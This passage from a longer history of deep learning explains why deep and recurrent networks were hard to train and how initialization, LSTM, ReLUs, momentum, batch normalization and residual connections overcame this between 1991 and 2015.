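The theorem generalizes this to networks of any size. If a network stores a bit by settling into a region where disturbances shrink, the starting state's influence on the later state goes to zero, and so does the gradient. Outside such regions, disturbances can grow until they push the network into the wrong state. Such a network can be robust to noise or efficiently trainable by gradient descent over long spans, "but not both". *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, a 1995 conference paper, explains that for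 many units the single factor becomes a matrix, and the difficulty lies in the product of the matrices for all the steps.

The experiment used a deliberately easy task, in which gradient descent had only to find the right early inputs for a single unit. The correct answer depended on the first three values of a sequence, and the rest were noise. Even with a suitable starting weight, training seldom succeeded on long sequences.

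Bengio and colleagues also tried other ways of training networks. Adjusting the learning rate separately for each weight beat ordinary backpropagation but still got worse as sequences grew. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a bad one, solved all three of their test problems but took about ten times as long as the other methods. They claimed only that training becomes increasingly inefficient, not that it becomes impossible, and noted that training on short sequences first could help a great deal when the task had short versions. They also pointed out that ordinary deep networks might suffer from a related problem, since an unrolled recurrent network is a very deep network with shared weights.

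### How long short-term memory keeps the error alive

In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, or LSTM, which builds on the linear unit from the 1991 thesis. That unit added up everything it received, so the weights leading into it had to let the important input through at one moment and keep all later inputs out, but a fixed weight cannot do both.

LSTM surrounds the linear unit, called a cell, with gates. A gate is a sigmoid unit whose output, between 0 and 1, multiplies another signal. The network works as follows:

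1. It computes some new content, g, and an input gate, i, from the current input and its own previous outputs.
2. It adds the gated content to what the cell already holds: new cell value = old cell value + (i × g).
3. It passes the cell's value through an S-shaped curve, multiplies it by an output gate, and sends the result to the rest of the network.
4. On the backward pass, the error returns through the addition in step 2. Raising the old cell value by a small amount raises the new one by exactly the same amount, so the factor is 1 at every step.

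Suppose the network reads an A or a B, then 100 irrelevant letters, and must then output the first letter. A trained network might open its input gate to 0.95 at the start and store 0.95 for A or −0.95 for B. If it then holds the gate at 0.01, the later letters each add about 0.01 with random signs, which typically totals about 0.1 over 100 steps, too little to erase the stored value. Early in training the gates are about half open and the cell fills with noise, but the error still reaches the first letter at full strength, so gradient descent can train the gate to close. In an ordinary sigmoid unit with a weight of 1 to itself, at most 0.25¹⁰⁰ of the error would reach the first letter, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

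LSTM is consistent with the 1994 theorem, which concerns networks that resist noise by shrinking it. An LSTM cell keeps a disturbance the same size and relies on the gate to keep disturbances out. The factor of 1 applies only to the path through the cell. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cut off the error signals that would otherwise leave through the gates and travel back through the rest of the network. They reported that LSTM could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, even in noisy sequences.

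In 2000 Felix Gers and colleagues added a forget gate, which multiplies the old cell value before the network adds anything new. This lets the network clear a cell that would otherwise keep accumulating content. Each step back through the cell then multiplies the error by the gate's value, so a gate held at 0.99 preserves 37 percent of the error over 100 steps.

Sequence networks benefited first, partly because researchers could not keep them shallow. Someone classifying pictures could avoid the worst of the problem by using two hidden layers, but someone working with sequences of 100 steps could not. The remedy also suits sequences because a recurrent network has the same units at every step, so each cell has an obvious previous value. In an ordinary deep network, the fifth unit of one layer has no particular connection with the fifth unit of the next, and the equivalent remedy, the residual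 connection, became common only after 2015. Recognition came slowly even for sequences. Schmidhuber dates the first official competitions won by recurrent networks to 2009.

### The fear of local minima

Many researchers instead blamed failed training on local minima, which Minsky and Papert had warned of in 1988. There was some evidence for this in small networks. One of the random search methods that Bengio and colleagues tested accepted only changes that lowered the error. It worked on two of their problems but failed on parity, where the network had two units and seven adjustable numbers. They thought local minima were the likely cause.

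Being stuck and being slow are easy to confuse, though. A chain of two linear units with weights u and v, an input of 1 and a target of 1 has the error

E = ½(uv − 1)².

When both weights are 0, the gradient is zero and the error is 0.5. This point is a saddle, because the error falls if the weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. The error is zero at every minimum. But if training starts with both weights at 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the error falls by less than 1 percent in the first 20 steps, and the weights take more than 40 steps to reach 0.5. Someone who stopped after 20 steps could think the network had settled in a poor minimum.

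In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that large networks have far more saddle points than poor local minima. At a local minimum the error must curve upwards in every direction. If each of 100 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, only about one flat point in 10³⁰ would be a minimum. The directions in a real network are not independent, but results from statistical physics suggest a similar pattern for random surfaces, where flat points with a high error are nearly always saddles and the minima lie close to the lowest possible error. In small networks trained on downsized images, Dauphin's group found that flat points with a higher error had more downward directions.

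Anna Choromanska, LeCun and colleagues followed in 2015 with a mathematical model of the error surface, which predicts that the minima of a large network have errors within a narrow band. When they trained many networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, the results became more alike as the hidden layer grew. The few networks that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams saw get stuck in 1986 fit this pattern, since they had barely enough connections.

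This answers the general fear well but is a weak guarantee. To obtain their model, Choromanska's group had to assume, among other things, that the paths through a network switch on independently of the input, which they admitted was unrealistic. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir later proved that some simple networks with six to twenty hidden units have poor local minima, even when a network of exactly that size could fit the data perfectly. In their experiments, adding a few extra units made such minima much rarer. The reassuring result also came after researchers had learned to train large networks, so it explains their success but didn't contribute to it. And even a surface with no bad minima can have plateaus where training is very slow.

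### A proof about three units

A theorem that Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest first presented in 1988 seemed more final. They considered a network with any number of inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output unit, and proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of training examples is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a manageable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists think none exists. For a single threshold unit, by contrast, standard methods answer the same question efficiently.

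The core of the proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle into training data. The puzzle asks for a way to divide people between two rooms so that no committee on a given list ends up entirely in one room. The network has one input per person, and its output unit switches on only when both hidden units are on. The training examples are:

- all inputs off, with a target of 1;
- each person's input on alone, with a target of 0;
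- for each committee, its members' inputs on together, with a target of 1.

If some weights fit these examples, then for each person alone at least one hidden unit must be off. That person goes in the room that corresponds to that unit. Suppose a whole committee of m people landed in the same room. The unit for that room is on when all inputs are off, so its bias b is positive. It is off for each member alone, so each member's weight is −b or lower. When all the members are present, its total is at most b − mb, which is never above zero, so the unit is off and the network wrongly outputs 0. Weights that fit the examples therefore give a valid division of the people, and any valid division can be turned back into suitable weights. So a fast training method that never failed would also solve the puzzle. Blum and Rivest added further examples to force the output unit to behave in the required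 way.

The proof is sound, and Schmidhuber cites similar results for deeper networks, but it shows only that some training sets are hard in the worst case. Those sets encode the committee puzzle, and photographs of digits do not. The proof also requires a perfect fit from a network of fixed, minimal size. Blum and Rivest themselves gave an example in which a more powerful network makes a hard training problem easier. The random-label experiment in the first section supports this, since large networks fitted even meaningless labels without much trouble. But nobody has a general theorem that separates easy data sets from hard ones, so the answer rests largely on experience.

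### LeCun's digit readers

Some of that experience was already available in 1989. At Bell Laboratories, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. They used backpropagation throughout the network and trained it on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misread 5 percent of 2,007 new digits.

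Its most important feature was its convolutional design. Each unit in the first hidden layer took input from only a small patch of the image, five pixels by five. The layer had twelve groups of 64 units. The units in a group covered different patches but shared the same 25 weights, so together they could detect one pattern, such as a short vertical stroke, anywhere in the image. If each of the 768 units had been connected to every pixel with its own weights, the layer would have had about 197,000 adjustable numbers. Instead it had 1,068, including a separate bias for each unit. This made the network much less likely to overfit a few thousand examples.

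The network also largely avoided the vanishing gradient. The error passed back through only three hidden layers, and LeCun used a scaled tanh function instead of the sigmoid, with a slope slightly above 1 near the middle. He also scaled each unit's starting weights according to its number of inputs. Others later used similar methods as part of their approach to training deeper networks.

By 1998 his group had a larger version, LeNet-5, with about 60,000 adjustable numbers. Trained on the 60,000 training images in the MNIST collection, it misread 0.95 percent of the test digits. Adding distorted copies to the training images lowered the error to 0.8 percent. Banks used related networks to read several million checks a day. It was therefore already clear in the 1990s that backpropagation could train a useful network with several hidden layers, given a suitable design and enough labeled data.

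### Why many researchers chose support vector machines

The strongest competitor came from the same laboratory. In the early 1990s Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues developed the support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes with the widest possible margin on either side. For targets t of 1 and −1, it finds weights that

minimize ½|w|², subject to t × (w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example,

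where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. Making the weights small makes the margin wide. This is a convex problem, with a single lowest point in the shape of a bowl, and standard methods reliably find it. Two people with the same data and settings get the same answer, whereas two runs of a neural network usually differ.

A straight boundary can compute exclusive-or if the product of the two inputs is added as a third input. This product replaces the hidden unit in the first section's hand-built network. Support vector machines add such products with little computation by using a formula called a kernel. A 256-pixel image has about 186 million products of up to four pixels, but training doesn't have to compute each one. It needs only a measure of similarity between pairs of images, which the kernel (1 + x·x′)⁴ gives in a few hundred multiplications.

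On MNIST, a support vector machine trained with shifted copies of the digits also reached an error of 0.8 percent, without a specially designed architecture. Support vector machines had far fewer settings to adjust, and a theory connected their margin to performance on new data. Their main practical weakness was that the number of pairs of examples grows with the square of the number of examples, but this seldom mattered because most data sets of the time held at most tens of thousands of examples. The kernel also fixes the features in advance, whereas a neural network learns them in its hidden layers, but this weakness was easy to overlook on data sets of that size.

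The move away from neural networks was therefore reasonable on the evidence, though taste also played a part. In the interview that Liu reproduces, the host, Lukas Biewald, remembers the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller telling him around 2003 that the best handwriting systems were neural networks, but that they were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. Norvig recalls researchers discussing what to change for the sake of a single digit in the collection. He considers LeCun's system over-engineered but concedes that it beat the alternatives. These are memories from almost two decades later, but they suggest that some people attributed the networks' success to patient tinkering that would not carry over to other problems.

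In 1995 Vapnik and Larry Jackel, who led the department at Bell Laboratories, made two bets, each for a dinner. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a quantitative theory of why large neural networks work, and lost. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still use neural networks like those of 1995, and also lost.

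## What made deep networks trainable between 2006 and 2015?

In 2005, most researchers still avoided networks with more than two or three hidden layers. By 2015, they could train networks with more than a hundred. They used several remedies, most of which affect the factor by which each layer multiplies the signals passing through it.

### Training one layer at a time

Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto began by avoiding the long backward pass. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained each layer separately before joining the layers. They built the network from restricted Boltzmann machines, which have a layer of visible units to hold the data and a layer of hidden units, with the same weights carrying signals in both directions. Each unit is either on or off, and the sigmoid of its total input gives the probability that it is on.

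The aim is to find weights with which the hidden units can regenerate the data. Training one layer works as follows:

1. Set the visible units to a training image, then switch each hidden unit on or off at random with the probability its total gives.
2. Use the hidden units to reconstruct the image in the visible units, then compute the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
3. Raise each weight in proportion to how often its two units were on together for the real images, and lower it in proportion to how often they were on together for the reconstructions.

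If a pixel and a hidden unit are both on for 40 of 100 images but for only 25 of the 100 reconstructions, the weight between them rises by 0.15 times the learning rate. Error signals don't have to cross more than one layer, so they don't fade along the way.

The researchers then froze these weights, computed the hidden units' values for every image, and used them as the training data for the next restricted Boltzmann machine. After stacking enough layers, they adjusted all the weights together. They proved that, under certain conditions, each new layer improves a lower bound on the probability the network assigns to the training data. The proof does not cover the quick three-step procedure, which is an approximation.

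Hinton and colleagues' digit-reading network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. It misread 1.25 percent of the MNIST test digits, compared with 1.4 percent for a support vector machine and 1.5 percent for the best ordinary backpropagation networks. LeNet-5 had already reached 0.8 percent, but its design and its distorted training images drew on knowledge of how pictures work, which Hinton's group deliberately left out. The gain over ordinary backpropagation was small, 25 of the 10,000 test digits, but it came from a deep network of a kind most people thought untrainable.

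A harder test the same year was training deep autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Hinton and Salakhutdinov reported in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (2006) that gradient descent trains these networks well only if the starting weights are close to a good solution, and they used layer-wise pre-training to find such weights. Their autoencoder for digits went from 784 pixels through layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units to 30, then back through the same sizes in reverse. This network and two similar ones, for images of curves and faces, became a standard test of deep training.

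### Why pre-training helped

In 2009 and 2010, Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues investigated why layer-wise pre-training helped. They trained hundreds of networks from different random starts, with and without it. The pre-trained networks made fewer errors on handwritten digits that were not in the training data, and their results varied less from run to run.

Erhan's group tested whether pre-training helped only by giving the weights a suitable size. They drew random starting weights from the same distribution as pre-trained weights, but recovered little of the benefit. They also found that pre-training made results on new digits worse when the layers were small. This suggested that pre-training acts as a regularizer, which reduces overfitting by restricting the solutions that training can reach. A small network has fewer solutions available to begin with, so restricting them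 further hurts its performance.

Other evidence fits the regularization explanation less well. A regularizer should matter less as the training data grow, but Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, cite experiments in which pre-training still helped with very large training sets. They also cite a 2007 result that training one layer at a time helps even when every layer learns from labels. Pre-training therefore seemed to make optimization easier as well. These results did not establish that deep networks needed pre-training, because the networks trained without it started from the usual random weights of the time, which turned out to be too small.

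### Hessian-free optimization

Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, took the same autoencoders and trained them from random weights. He thought that gradient descent was failing because of the shape of the error surface, which in places resembles a long valley with steep sides and a nearly level floor. A small example with two weights is

E = ½(100u² + v²).

The surface curves 100 times more sharply along u than along v. A learning rate above 0.02 makes u overshoot farther with each step, so the rate has to be small. At 0.01, u reaches its best value in one step, but v covers only 1 percent of its remaining distance per step and takes about 460 steps to cover 99 percent of the original distance. In a real network the difference in curvature can be far greater, and progress along the valley floor so slow that it can look like a local minimum.

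Newton's method solves this by dividing the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction. In the example, both weights reach the bottom in one step. The method also compensates for vanishing gradients. Martens pointed out that where the gradient shrinks in the early layers, the curvature shrinks in much the same way, so dividing the gradient by the curvature gives a step of reasonable size.

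Newton's method needs the curvature for every pair of weights, a table called the Hessian. The digit autoencoder has about 2.8 million weights, so its Hessian has about 8 trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization avoids writing the table down:

1. It approximates the error surface around the current weights, w, by a bowl.
2. To find how the gradient changes along a direction d, it computes one extra gradient a short distance ε away. The change is (gradient at w + εd − gradient at w)/ε.
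3. A procedure called conjugate gradient uses a series of such measurements to find a point near the bottom of the bowl.
4. The weights move there, and the process starts again with a new bowl.

Training rarely took more than 200 of these moves, although a single move could require hundreds of measurements. Optimization researchers had used the method for decades, but Martens found that standard versions did not work for neural networks. Among other changes, he limited the moves when the bowl was a poor approximation, and he started each search from the previous answer, which improved performance about tenfold.

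The table gives the average squared reconstruction errors on training images and on new images for two of the three problems.

| Starting weights and method | Curves, training / new | MNIST, training / new |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, older optimizer | 0.74 / 0.82 | 2.31 / 2.72 |
| Random, Hessian-free | 0.11 / 0.20 | 1.64 / 2.78 |
| Pre-trained, Hessian-free | 0.10 / 0.21 | 1.63 / 2.46 |

Martens had run the 2006 method for much longer than its inventors did, so the comparison was not biased against it. With the better optimizer, pre-training barely changed the training error. It still lowered the error on new digits from 2.78 to 2.46, which supports the idea that it also acted as a regularizer. The evidence from the third problem, Faces, is weaker because Martens could not reproduce the 2006 result there.

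The method also worked on ordinary recurrent networks, without the memory cells of LSTM. Martens and Sutskever (2011), in *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, trained them on artificial tasks that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had designed to be too hard for such networks, with gaps of 100 steps or more. For the hardest tasks, they had to penalize updates that changed the hidden units too much, because a tiny change in the weights can have large effects once the network has applied the weights a hundred times. Their networks also beat LSTMs of similar size on video, music and speech data.

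### How large the starting weights should be

Hessian-free optimization worked despite badly scaled signals, but it was complicated. Glorot and Bengio instead looked for starting weights that would keep the signals well scaled.

Their derivation treats each unit as linear, which is roughly true of tanh units while their totals are small. A unit's total is the sum of n products, each a weight times an input. If the weights and inputs are independent and average zero, the variances of the products add up:

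variance of the total = n × variance of the weights × variance of the inputs.

With 500 units per layer and weights of variance 1, the signal's variance grows 500-fold at every layer, or by a factor of about 10²⁷ over ten layers. The signal's variance stays steady if the number of units per layer times the variance of the weights equals 1. For 500 units, the weights must have a variance of 0.002, so a typical weight has a magnitude of about 0.045.

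The same argument applies to the backward pass, where each unit's error signal is a sum over the units in the next layer. Holding that signal steady requires the variance of the weights to be 1 divided by the number of outgoing connections. If the two layers differ in width, no single value satisfies both conditions, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

variance of the weights = 2/(n_in + n_out),

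where n_in and n_out are the widths of the layers before and after the weights. For weights between a layer of 1,000 units and one of 500, the forward condition asks for 0.001, the backward condition asks for 0.002, and the compromise is about 0.0013.

Researchers at the time usually drew starting weights uniformly at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The variance of such weights is 1/(3n), so each layer cut the signal's variance to a third, and after five layers about 0.4 percent remained. For layers of equal width, the new rule makes the starting weights √3, or about 1.7, times as large.

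One test used an endless supply of generated pictures, which removed any risk of overfitting. The network had to identify the one or two shapes in each picture, which could be triangles, parallelograms or ellipses. With five hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units, the error was 27.2 percent with the old starting weights and 15.6 percent with the new ones. The improvement was much smaller on MNIST, from 1.76 to 1.64 percent, and on small color photographs, from 55.9 to 52.9 percent.

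Sigmoid networks did much worse on the shapes, with an error of 82.6 percent, compared with about 89 percent for guessing among the nine possible answers. Glorot and Bengio recorded the units' outputs during training and found that those of the last hidden layer quickly fell to 0 and got stuck there. They suggested that the random early layers at first produce nothing useful, so training pushes their signals to the output layer towards zero. A sigmoid's curve is flat at that end, so almost no error passes back, whereas a tanh unit's slope is greatest at zero. A network with four hidden layers recovered after about 100 rounds of training, but one with five never did.

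One of their measurements complicates the usual account of vanishing gradients. With the old starting weights, the error signal shrank on its way back to the early layers, but the weight gradients were at first similarly weak in every layer. A weight's gradient also depends on its input, and the inputs shrank from the first layer to the last. The weight gradients began to differ in size between layers only as training went on.

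### Rectified linear units

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 when it is active, so it passes the error back at full strength, whereas a sigmoid passes back a quarter at most. An inactive unit has a slope of 0 and passes back nothing, but most units are active for some examples, and their weights can change on those. A unit that is inactive for every example gets no gradient and may never become active again.

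Kunihiko Fukushima had used rectified linear units (ReLUs) in 1969, but the sudden bend at zero and the flat half of the curve made them look unsuitable for gradient descent. In 2011, *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot et al.) showed that these features did not prevent deep networks from training well. With plenty of labeled data, deep ReLU networks reached their best performance without pre-training. AlexNet used ReLUs a year later.

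ReLUs need slightly different starting weights. If a unit's total is equally likely to be positive or negative, the ReLU discards half of the signal, so the average square of the output is half the variance of the total. To make up for this, the weights need twice the variance:

variance of the weights = 2/n.

Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published this rule in 2015. With the older variance of 1/n, the signal's average square halves at each layer and falls to about a billionth after 30 layers. Their 30-layer network learned nothing with the older rule but trained successfully with the new one, although the starting weights differed only by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. A 22-layer network learned with either rule. The first section described this kind of single-change experiment as good evidence for an obstacle.

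### Momentum and the 2013 experiments

Researchers who improved the starting weights often changed the optimizer too, so the effects of the two changes remained hard to separate. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues varied them one at a time in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013).

Momentum is a small addition to gradient descent. Each weight keeps part of its previous movement, or velocity:

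velocity = (μ × old velocity) − (learning rate × gradient)

new weight = old weight + velocity,

where μ is a number between 0 and 1. If the gradient stays the same, the velocity builds up to 1/(1 − μ) times an ordinary step, which is 10 times for μ = 0.9 and 1,000 times for μ = 0.999. In the valley example, the gradient along the floor keeps pointing the same way, so the steps accumulate. Across the valley it keeps changing sign, so they largely cancel. Momentum thus has some of the effect of dividing by the curvature, at almost no extra cost.

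Boris Polyak proposed momentum in 1964 and proved that, near a minimum where the steepest curvature is R times the gentlest, it needs about √R times fewer steps than plain gradient descent. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a variant that computes the gradient at the point the weights are about to reach at their current velocity, so it corrects overshoots sooner. Neural network researchers lost interest in momentum after the 1990s because in theory it gives no advantage in the last phase of training, when the randomness of the samples dominates. Sutskever and colleagues argued that deep networks spend most of their training time in an earlier phase, when momentum helps a lot.

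The experiments used the three autoencoders from 2006, which had between 7 and 11 layers, and kept the old sigmoid units. The starting weights came from sparse initialization, a scheme from the Hessian-free work in which each unit receives signals from only 15 randomly chosen units in the previous layer. The weights on those 15 connections are random with variance 1, and the unit's other incoming weights are zero. Each run made 750,000 updates, with 200 images per update. For the digits, this meant 2,500 passes through the 60,000 training images. For each level of momentum, the researchers tried several learning rates and reported the best result.

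| Problem | Training error without momentum | With Nesterov momentum | With improved Hessian-free method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.48 | 0.074 | 0.058 |
| MNIST | 2.1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Faces | 36.4 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

The runs with and without momentum started from the same kind of weights, so momentum caused the drop in error from 2.1 to 0.73 on the digits and from 36.4 to 7.7 on the faces. The much more complicated Hessian-free method was only slightly better, and it used a different amount of computation.

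The researchers then kept the momentum and changed the scale of the starting weights. Doubling the weights raised the error on Curves only slightly, from 0.074 to 0.083, but halving them raised it to 16, more than 200 times the original error.

The previous section's rough formula for the factor per layer, slope × w × √n, helps explain why. With weights of typical size 1 and 15 connections per unit, the factor is at most 0.97, so ten layers preserve up to 72 percent of the signal. With weights half as large, the factor is at most 0.48, and ten layers preserve less than a thousandth. Sigmoid units, which Glorot and Bengio had advised against using with small random weights, could therefore work in an 11-layer network if the weights were large enough to offset the sigmoid's gentle slope.

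The amount of momentum also had to change during training. Sutskever and colleagues raised μ gradually, then lowered it to 0.9 for the last 1,000 updates, which reduced the error on the digits from 1.20 to 0.73. Lowering it sooner gave worse final results, even when training seemed to have stalled. They suspected that the weights were still moving along the valley floor while bouncing between its sides, and that this progress did not yet show in the error. Someone who tuned the method by watching the error from hour to hour would have wrongly concluded that training had stalled.

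They repeated the experiment with recurrent networks of 100 tanh units. In one task the network read a sequence of about 80 numbers and had to output the sum of the two that were marked. Its error exceeded 0.04 in 39 percent of cases without strong momentum, and in 0.025 percent with Nesterov momentum of 0.995. These networks also needed carefully chosen starting weights, which for some connections had to be as small as 0.001 to stop irrelevant inputs from overwriting what the network had stored. The Hessian-free method was somewhat more reliable here and less sensitive to the starting weights.

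Sutskever and colleagues concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights had probably failed because of poor initialization. Their experiments support this well for deep autoencoders, where halving the starting weights was enough to ruin training. They measured only training error, so the results do not show that the networks would have done well on new data. But training error was the right measure, because these networks had been failing to fit even their training images. The successful recipe required no mathematics later than 1983. LeCun had been scaling his starting weights by the number of inputs since 1989, but his networks were too shallow to show how much this mattered.

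### Batch normalization

Good starting weights keep the signals well scaled at first, but the scale can drift as the weights change during training. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalization, which corrects the scale at every training step.

Networks usually train on small batches of examples. For each unit, batch normalization takes the totals across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit's totals for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies the result by one adjustable number and adds another, so training can still change the scale if that lowers the error. Doubling all of a unit's incoming weights doubles both the totals and their standard deviation, so the normalized values stay the same.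 The size of the starting weights therefore matters much less.

Ioffe and Szegedy added batch normalization to one of Google's best image classifiers and, with some further changes, matched the original's accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. They also tested a version that used sigmoids instead of ReLUs. It classified almost 70 percent of the images correctly with batch normalization, but never did better than guessing among the 1,000 categories without it.

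Batch normalization has held up better than the explanation Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy gave for it in 2015. They thought it worked by keeping each layer's inputs from shifting while earlier layers learned. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added shifting noise after the normalization, and the networks still trained about as fast. Santurkar's group argued that batch normalization makes the error surface smoother, so that larger training steps are safe.

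### Residual connections

With these remedies, researchers could train plain networks of 20 or 30 layers, but adding more layers made the results worse. In 2015, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun compared plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Both networks used ReLUs, batch normalization and the researchers' own initialization rule. The 56-layer network had a higher error on both new images and the training images.

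Overfitting cannot explain why the deeper network did worse, because its error was higher even on the training data. Lack of capacity cannot explain it either, because the deeper network could copy the shallower one exactly if its 36 extra layers passed their input on unchanged. A good setting of the weights therefore existed, but gradient descent did not find it. Vanishing gradients were also an unlikely cause, since Kaiming He's group checked that the error signals kept a healthy size as they passed back through the layers.

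Their remedy was to make passing the input on unchanged the default. They grouped the layers into blocks of two, and added each block's input to its output:

output = x + F(x),

where x is the input and F(x) is what the two layers compute. If the weights in a block are near zero, F(x) is near zero and the block simply copies its input. The layers then have to learn only how the output should differ from the input, which is why He called the connections residual.

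The backward pass benefits too, because the error passing back through a block is multiplied by 1 plus the slope of F, rather than by the slope of F alone as in a plain network. A 56-layer network has 27 such blocks. When their 27 factors of (1 + slope) are multiplied out, one of the terms is exactly 1, so part of the error signal reaches the first block undiminished. LSTM's memory cell works on the same principle, with time steps in place of layers. Schmidhuber's group had published a gated version for deep networks, called highway networks, a few months before He's version.

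On the much larger ImageNet collection, a plain 34-layer network had an error of 28.5 percent, slightly worse than the 27.9 percent of an 18-layer one. Adding residual connections left the 18-layer network's error at 27.9 percent but reduced the 34-layer network's to 25.0 percent. Residual networks of up to 152 layers had even lower error and won that year's ImageNet competition.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) describes a network of 1,202 layers trained on CIFAR-10. Its error was below 0.1 percent on the training images but 7.9 percent on new ones, compared with 6.4 percent on new images for a network of 110 layers. Optimization was no longer the difficulty, and 50,000 training images were probably too few for so large a network.

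Researchers still disagree about why the plain 56-layer network did so badly. In 2018, Lechao Xiao and colleagues at Google showed that residual connections are not strictly necessary by training a 10,000-layer network without them or batch normalization, using specially constructed starting weights. The extra depth did not make the network more accurate, however, and residual connections make deep networks just as trainable with much less care in choosing the starting weights.

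### Which remedies lasted

The techniques still in use take little computation and work with almost any kind of network. Scaling the starting weights by the width of the layer adds no computation to training. ReLUs are faster to compute than sigmoids, and ReLUs or smoother variants are still the usual choice for hidden layers, although gates still use sigmoids. Adam, the optimizer behind many large networks, combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight. Residual connections are standard in large language models. These models also normalize their signals, usually across the units of a layer rather than across a batch, so that the result for one text doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch.

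Researchers favored momentum over Hessian-free optimization because momentum gave nearly the same results with a few lines of code. But Hessian-free optimization had shown three years earlier that random starting weights did not by themselves make deep networks untrainable.

Researchers dropped layer-wise pre-training because better starting weights, ReLUs and momentum made optimization easier without a separate training stage for every layer. The method also improved results on new data, but this advantage mattered most when labeled examples were scarce, and it shrank as labeled datasets grew. Martens noted another limitation, that no effective form of the method existed for recurrent networks or for autoencoders whose two halves differ. Language-model pre-training later revived the use of unlabeled data, but it uses gradient descent to train all the layers at once from random weights.

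## Was the missing piece an idea, a faster computer or more data?

According to Gao's University of Waterloo lecture slides, *A brief history of deep learning*, Geoffrey Hinton gave four reasons why backpropagation disappointed people for so long: labeled data sets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers initialized the weights "in a stupid way", and they used the wrong type of nonlinearity.

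Hinton has also given a shorter explanation of the delay. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) blamed only shortages of data and computing power in a prologue to the reprint of their 2012 AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They wrote that many researchers had wrongly concluded that training a deep network from random weights was too difficult. But Hinton and Sutskever had also worked on the 2013 momentum experiments, in which halving the starting weights was enough to ruin training. The same people have explained the delay differently depending on which networks they had in mind. Experiments that changed one factor and held the others roughly fixed are a better guide to its causes than anyone's summary.

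### Starting weights and activation functions

The evidence is fairly clear that bad starting weights were an obstacle. Kaiming He's group got a 30-layer network to train by changing only the scale of its starting weights. But the problem appeared only beyond a certain depth, which varied with the type of unit, and few people in 1990 were training networks deep enough to run into it.

The activation function is harder to judge because its effect varied so much. Glorot and Bengio's sigmoid network with five hidden layers never recovered from its bad start. In a smaller test, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a four-layer network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, once with ReLUs and once with tanh units, choosing the best learning rate for each. The ReLU network reached a training error of 25 percent six times faster, so changing the activation function saved as much time as using a computer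 six times faster. AlexNet took five to six days to train, and at the same ratio a tanh version would have taken about a month. The team thought it could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

A group in Switzerland tested most directly whether faster computers were the missing piece. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked whether deep networks trained with ordinary backpropagation really failed or only needed more training time. They used a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed to produce video game graphics. It does many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks because the units in a layer can all be computed at the same time. Training ran about 40 times faster than on an ordinary processor.

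Cireşan and colleagues trained networks with between two and nine hidden layers, without convolutions, layer-wise pre-training or momentum. The best had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. After 114.5 hours of training, it misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, an error rate of 0.35 percent. The previous record was 0.39 percent, from a more complicated method. They concluded that progress in hardware may be more important than in algorithms.

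The researchers also rotated, stretched and warped every digit slightly before each pass through the training images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. This gave it an almost unlimited supply of examples, and the researchers credited the deformations with preventing overfitting.

The other factor, which the group did not discuss, was the starting weights. The group drew them uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, a variance of 0.05²/3, or about 0.00083. For layers of 1,000 units, Glorot and Bengio's rule gives 0.001, while the usual practice of the time gave 0.00033. The group also used LeCun's scaled tanh, whose slope of 1.14 at the center made up for the variance being slightly below 0.001. Whether by luck or experience, the supposedly plain method started with signals of nearly the right size. The experiment therefore shows how much a fast chip could do for a network with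 suitable starting weights, but it is little evidence about a network without them.

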